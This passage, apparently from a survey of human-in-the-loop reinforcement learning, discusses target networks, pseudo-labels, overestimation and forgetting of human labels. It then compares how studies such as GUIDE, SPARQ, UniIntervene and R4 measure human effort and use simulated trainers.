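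*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* reports a similar pattern in experiments that varied the period between target updates. With short periods, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium periods, it was fast but then stopped improving, and with long periods it succeeded slowly. For tabular Q-learning, the paper proves that lengthening the period geometrically during training reduces the experience needed to reach a given accuracy. An agent could therefore update its target often at first, when a new label's effect still has to spread to distant states, and less often later.

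*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that a target network affects how training reaches a solution but not the solution itself. A target network therefore can't remove the bias in the table above, for example. These proofs also don't cover a neural critic trained on both human labels and TD targets, which most of the methods with human teachers use.

### Doing without the delayed copy

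The target network delays every label, which is a good reason to drop it. Several groups have tried, with mixed results. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that target networks act as a hidden regularizer. Replacing them with an explicit penalty on changes in the critic's outputs improved performance. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) shows that DQN can diverge in realistic settings even with its target network. It offers a variant that provably converges and that learned several Atari games DQN could not.

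*CrossQ* (2019) removes the target network and relies on careful normalization inside the critic. However, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* that later work improved CrossQ by restoring the target network. They also found that CrossQ's kind of normalization hurt performance on Atari.

Vincent and colleagues' own method keeps a delayed copy of only the critic's last layer and shares the rest. On 15 Atari games, removing the target network altogether cut average performance during training by 10%. With nine output heads, each learning from the one before, the method did 6% better than the version with a full target network. Each head is one bootstrapping step further along, so in principle a human label could move back several steps between target updates. Nobody has reported testing that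 with a human teacher. In a result closer to interactive learning, which Vincent and colleagues mention, Lindström and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent could drop the target network after pretraining on expert demonstrations.

The method by Pleiss and colleagues favours steps where the critic and its delayed copy agree, which might make it a poor fit for corrections. A new label changes the critic before it changes the copy, so the two would disagree most on the steps the person has just corrected.

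### A trainer whose standard moves

The contraction proof assumes fixed labels, but people change their labels in response to the agent. If the labels drift slowly and independently of the agent, the value table tracks them, and its solution never moves by more than the largest change in a label. Labels that depend on the agent's behaviour are harder to handle.

Suppose a mistaken label holds the value of moving left from S4 at 0.2. The person rates moving right as 1 when the agent has been turning back, and as 0 once moving right has become routine. If the program stores the latest rating as the value of moving right, the agent moves right until the rating drops to 0, which makes left the higher-valued action. The agent then turns back, the person rates its next move to the right as 1, and the cycle repeats. Averaging the ratings only slows the cycle, because the zeros eventually bring the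 average below 0.2.

The remedy is to interpret such ratings as comparisons with the agent's current behaviour, as COACH does. A rating of zero for a routine move then leaves the policy unchanged. COACH's convergence proof assumes that these comparisons are exact on average, which the virtual-dog experiment did not show.

### Pseudo-labels that confirm a mistake

Pseudo-labels, which favour whatever action the delayed copy already prefers, can make a mistake permanent even when the TD targets are right.

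Let reaching S5 pay 1, and suppose the copy wrongly prefers left in S3. The critic minimises the squared TD error for each of the two moves plus an equally weighted margin loss, which asks for left to beat right by 0.05. After repeated copying, the values settle as follows:

| Move from S3 | TD target | Settled value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Left | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Every new copy prefers left and produces the same pseudo-label. The agent keeps turning back, even though its own targets are higher for going on. If the margin loss had a weight below about 0.29, the TD errors would outweigh it and the preference would reverse.

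A human correction in S3 also breaks the loop, because it replaces the pseudo-label there. In ICoPro's Atari tests, the stabilizing effect of pseudo-labels outweighed any mistakes they preserved, but the proxy reward was fairly reliable. Where the proxy reward is poor and corrections are few, fewer TD targets would counteract a wrong pseudo-label, so giving pseudo-labels less weight seems prudent.

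### Actions nobody has tried

The maximum in a TD target uses the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one whose value is overestimated. Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth zero, with independent estimation errors whose standard deviation is 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.15. If errors like this persist in every state, bootstrapping adds them up, and at γ = 0.9 the Q-values end up about 1.4 too high, an error larger than a label of 1.

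Ordinary exploration corrects this overestimation, because the agent tries the action and gets a lower return than estimated. A human teacher can prevent the correction by stepping in before the agent takes a bad action. The action then never enters the replay buffer, so its estimate is never updated toward a TD target of its own.

The standard remedy is double Q-learning, which uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, so an error does harm only if it occurs in both. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests, separating the two roles without bootstrapping from the delayed copy cut soft divergence from 61% of runs to 33%. Taking the value from the copy lowered the rate further. The agents in these tests explored freely, and the method can't help if both networks overrate the same untried action.

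Human feedback can also lower such estimates directly. PVP assigns a label of −1 only to the action the person rejected, whereas ICoPro's margin keeps the values of all other actions below that of the corrected action. The margin therefore covers untried actions, but only in states where the person or a pseudo-label has provided a better action.

### Forgetting old labels

Training a network on other states can change its estimate for a labeled state, whereas a table entry that the program holds fixed stays the same. In the two-state example, suppose the critic has learned the person's value h for the second state exactly, and the label then drops out of the replay buffer. Further updates to the first state raise the critic's estimate for the second state to 1.8h after one copy and 5.8h after three.

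The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep human steps in a separate buffer that never discards them and to draw a fixed share of every batch from it. Balanced batches helped PVP in CARLA, and ICoPro's fine-tuning phase, which has a similar purpose, helped in Hero. Neither test measured forgetting directly, because removing either one also weakened the labels' influence from the start. The driving agent that repeatedly lost its ability to pull away is more direct evidence of forgetting, but it is only an anecdote.

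Another option is to use the stored label h in the TD target, instead of the critic's current estimate, when the agent replays a step that leads to a labelled state. In the two-state example, the first state's target then stays at 0.9h however the critic changes, and the weight settles there at once. This restores the conditions of the tabular proof for that step, but few steps lead directly to a labelled state when feedback is sparse.

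Storing labels permanently also preserves judgements that the person no longer holds, such as early praise for merely approaching a goal. Keeping only the latest label for each state and action solves this where the person has judged the same pair twice, but that will be rare when labels are sparse. The program therefore has to either reduce the weight of labels as they age, which risks losing good ones, or ask the person to review them.

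## How much human effort is saved, and how that is measured

Reviewing old labels takes human effort that sparse feedback is supposed to save. Researchers often call their methods efficient, but they may be measuring efficiency in environment steps (the actions the agent takes while it learns), human judgements (such as scores, comparisons or corrections), or minutes of human attention.

### Steps, judgements and minutes

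Suppose the corridor agent makes one move a second. With one method, a person watches 600 moves live and gives 20 judgements. With another, the agent practises alone for 3,000 moves and stops 40 times to ask a question, and each answer takes the person five seconds.

| | Live feedback | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 600 | 3,000 |
| Judgements | 20 | 40 |
| Minutes spent watching or answering | 10 | 3.3 |
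| Minutes from start to finish | 10 | 53 |

Live feedback needs fewer steps and fewer judgements, but answering the questions takes a third as long as giving live feedback. This time saving disappears if the questions come without warning and the person has to stay nearby for all 53 minutes.

The counts can differ just as much within one method. ICoPro needs labels on at most 1% of steps, but each label comes from a recording of 25 steps, so the person may have to watch up to a quarter of all steps. In the MetaDrive tests of proxy value propagation, people controlled the car for 14,600 steps. At ten steps a second, they drove for 24 of the 67 minutes they spent supervising.

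Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use extra steps of agent behaviour to reduce the number of human judgements needed. Their program collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels each with the lowest possible reward without human input, and trains the reward model on these labels before a person compares any clips. Some of the labels are slightly wrong, but random behaviour rarely earns much reward. In simulated tests, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed it. On a physical robot making ten moves a second, the random steps would take 83 minutes and might cause damage.

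In another test of the method, 16 people compared two-second clips of a simulated pendulum or cart and pole. Each agent learned from 40 or 48 comparisons, and the method again beat the algorithm it builds on. Watching every clip once would have taken a participant at most six and a half minutes, but the sessions lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. The rest presumably went on instructions, practice, replays and waiting while the agent trained for 20,000 steps between batches of questions.

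### Getting more from each judgement

A score from 0 to 10 can carry more information than a click on "good" or "bad". In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested whether scoring also takes more effort. They showed 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers gave binary judgements and half gave scores. Scoring added only 34 seconds to the average session, which lasted 29 minutes 22 seconds with binary judgements.

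The workers rated one hundred clips and then, without being told, rated the same hundred again. Their binary judgements matched on 76.3% of the repeated clips. Their scores matched exactly on only 25.2%, but were within two points of each other on 77.7%. Random scores would be that close 40% of the time, whereas random binary judgements would match 50% of the time.

The binary result also gives a rough value for C, the probability that a judgement is correct, which Advise requires. If every judgement were independently correct with the same probability, 76.3% agreement would imply that C is about 0.86. The true value may be lower, because making the same mistake twice also counts as agreement.

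Scores are harder to learn from because people use the scale differently. Suppose a generous person gives 8 or 9 for moving right in the corridor and 5 or 6 for moving left. TAMER needs negative numbers for bad actions, but subtracting the midpoint of the scale, 5, leaves none. Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, about 7 in this example, and then puts each new score in whichever group keeps the two groups further apart. STEADY gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group.

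To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Scores corrected with STEADY led to an average return 4.2 points higher than binary feedback and 5.1 points higher than uncorrected scores, so the extra detail in the scores brought no benefit without the correction.

STEADY assumes that the person has seen both good and bad actions. Even if the corridor agent moves right every time, STEADY treats the lower scores as criticism. This problem didn't arise in the study, because half of the recorded attempts had failed. The workers also judged a fixed set of recordings, so the study can't show how well STEADY works when a person's standards rise as the agent improves.

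Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let eight people choose their own rating scales. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades to rate clips of a simulated robot arm, a one-legged hopping robot or both. The researchers' method, R4, takes one clip from each grade, adds up the rewards its model predicts for each clip, and ranks the clips by these totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade. If three clips have grades of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Because only the order of the grades matters, people don't have to space them evenly.

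With 100 ratings from each person, R4 trained the hopping robot to an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an earlier method that used the same ratings. Participants did more work than this, rating 115 clips of the hopping robot and 159 of the arm, from which the researchers drew 100 at random. The whole study took about an hour.

Participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the first three didn't fill in the survey. No participants compared clips instead of rating them, so it remains unclear whether ratings are less tiring than comparisons.

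In simulated tests, Kharyal and colleagues gave R4 and competing methods the same number of labels. A person would have to watch twice as many clips for the methods that use comparisons, because each comparison requires two clips and each rating only one. The equal budget therefore favours comparisons if effort is measured by viewing time, but it favours ratings if effort is measured by the number of labels, since a rating can carry more information than a choice between two clips.

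### Continuous feedback and a trainer that takes over

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaces separate judgements with continuous feedback. The person hovers a mouse over a scale while watching the agent, and the program reads a score between −1 and 1 at every step. It uses a fixed estimate of the person's reaction time, one or two seconds depending on the task, and adds the score to the task's own reward.

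Adding praise to the reward made the corridor agent pace back and forth. In two of GUIDE's three tasks, however, the agent loses 1 point at every step, so it can't gain reward overall by moving in a loop, even with constant praise.

Fifty adults with no previous training guided agents for ten minutes per task. The tasks were bowling, finding a treasure in a maze and catching a fleeing opponent in a maze. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict each person's scores, and its predictions then replaced those scores for another ten minutes of training.

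In the two maze tasks, agents trained with human feedback succeeded up to 30% more often than agents trained by the same algorithm without it, and matched their performance in half the time. Averaged over all 50 participants, their success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of agents trained with an updated version of Deep TAMER. In bowling, the methods did about equally well.

GUIDE uses far more judgements than a method with a "good" button, but takes only ten minutes of a person's time. The simulated trainer may have saved another ten minutes. However, Zhang and colleagues checked its predictions only by looking at examples, and they don't report a test in which the feedback stopped after ten minutes. The agents might have improved almost as much from the task's reward alone.

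### Asking only when progress stops

An agent can also reduce the number of judgements it needs by choosing when to ask. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a rule called SPARQ. The agent asks for help if its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a limited number of questions and must wait a while after each one.

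In the corridor, an agent moving back and forth between S2 and S3 gets no closer to the exit. With a patience of six steps, it would ask for help after three round trips. Under a rule based on uncertainty, it might never ask, because it could be confident in the wrong actions.

The test was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program answering the questions:

| When the agent asked | Success | Share of budget used |
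|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stopped (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ and random asking both matched the final success of constant questioning with half as many questions, so the saving came from asking less often rather than from choosing when to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking. They think it would have a clearer advantage in harder tasks, because this one was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They also expect its steady rate of questions to be less tiring than bursts, but no person took part in the test.

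### Handing takeovers to a program

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, go further and replace most human takeovers. Their system predicts what will follow the current action and uses that prediction to estimate a value between 0 and 1 for how close the robot is to finishing. For each of the last eight steps, it subtracts the gain in value from 0.005, then adds up the results, giving recent steps more weight. If the value has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, the total is positive and the system steps in. If the value has risen by 0.01 at every step, the total is negative and the robot carries on.

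To recover, the system searches a memory of earlier attempts for one with a similar difficulty. It picks a better state that the robot reached later in that attempt and steers towards it for eight steps.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on five real-robot tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. They report that people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL alone. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. The rise in success could be due to chance, since each task had only 20 tests, but the drop in human control is much larger.

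The intervention rate measures only the time a person spends at the controls. Someone still had to watch for unsafe or unfamiliar situations, so an hour of training took about an hour of human attention. The rate also excludes the work of collecting the earlier attempts that were used to train the value estimate and fill the memory. For a new task, someone would have to collect such attempts first.

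The measured saving in human effort can depend on whether researchers count takeovers or the share of steps under human control. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into a backpack, people took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the best comparison method, a reduction of 53%. People controlled 18.1% of steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the comparison method, a reduction of only 28%, so the average takeover was probably longer with Q-OIL.

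### What simulated trainers can show

A simulated trainer never gets tired, and it lets researchers repeat an experiment many times or control exactly how often the feedback is wrong. This makes it useful for testing how a particular kind of error affects an algorithm. However, it can predict how well the algorithm will work with people only if it behaves like them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight participants, all used to controlling robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 runs totaled about 200,000 steps, of which the participants controlled about 40,000. The researchers then judged every action by the value estimates of a fully trained policy.

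Many simulated trainers take over when the agent's latest action is bad enough. In the recordings, however, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. People usually stepped in after recent progress had stalled, when the value had levelled off or fallen. If the corridor agent turns back in S3, a typical simulated trainer intervenes at once, while a real person might wait until the agent has paced back and forth for a while. Slow reactions could explain part of this pattern.

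The corrections were also far from ideal. After the average human correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action. For demonstrations that people gave in advance, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. A simulated trainer that always demonstrates the best action therefore unfairly favors algorithms that imitate corrections.

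Teegavarapu and colleagues built a trainer that is likely to intervene when the value has risen too little over the last few steps. On held-out recordings, it identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a trainer that judged only the latest action. People had intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it picked, compared with 11% for the other trainer and 8% for random choices, so it is still a poor guide to whether a person will intervene at a given step.

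The progress-based simulated trainer did better at predicting which algorithms work well with people. Four participants supervised the training of six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers repeated the experiment with each simulated trainer. The six algorithms ranked in the same order with the progress-based trainer as with the participants. The trainer that judged the latest action favoured HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, and the one that intervened at random improved the results of HIL-SERL. The choice of simulated trainer can therefore change which baselines look strong.

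The perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from only four people and two tasks. Three of the six algorithms are also versions of Q-OIL: the full algorithm, one without the imitation term, and one without the bonus.

Simulated trainers seem to be more reliable stand-ins for people when the task is to judge recorded clips. In the cart-and-pole task, Muslimani and Taylor's method worked about as well with people as with a simulated teacher, and Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between the two for R4. This may be because the program chooses the clips, so the person decides only what to answer, not when to give feedback. But both studies were small.

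Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024, and found that only 22 had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Only 41% of those 22 included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail. Among the 18 that reported how many participants they had, the median was 19. The review left out work on language models and did not focus on live feedback. Zhang and colleagues say that most studies of live feedback have had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers.

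### Why results from different papers don't compare

Even with real people, a figure such as "57% fewer interventions" applies only to the experiment that produced it, partly because operators differ. In the GUIDE study, the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. In Q-OIL's tests on a single real arm, only one person supervised the robot. A difference between two papers' figures may therefore reflect the operators' skill more than the algorithms.

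Researchers also make tasks easier when people are involved, since long sessions are expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues reduced the variety of starting positions for their human participants. Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that an agent could learn from few comparisons. These choices are sensible, but they mean the reported effort is for unusually easy tasks.

The studies also measure time differently. GUIDE's ten minutes cover only the time spent giving feedback, while the hour in the R4 study includes instructions and surveys. UniIntervene's figures are shares of robot steps, and the length of a step depends on how often the robot acts. A thousand human steps last 100 seconds at ten actions per second and 200 seconds at five.

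The baselines are perhaps the least reliable part of these comparisons, because the researchers who set them up usually want their own method to win. HIL-SERL did well in UniIntervene's tests but failed to learn in Q-OIL's simulated tasks, which used real people and allowed 8,000 or 12,000 steps.

Studies sometimes test different algorithms under nearly the same name, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others. The original Deep TAMER chose from a short list of actions, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it for continuous actions. Muslimani and Taylor also adapted it, replacing human judgements with the value estimates of a fully trained agent. Their version of Deep TAMER scored 33 on a simulated walking task, while their own method scored 931.

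Some researchers take care to compare methods fairly. Kharyal and colleagues found that their own feedback schedule made the competing methods perform worse, so they reported those methods' results with the original settings. Muslimani and Taylor gave every competing method the same 50,000 random steps that their own method used. A full comparison of human effort would also need to give each method the same operators and the same number of minutes, and count the time people spend waiting or watching as well as answering.
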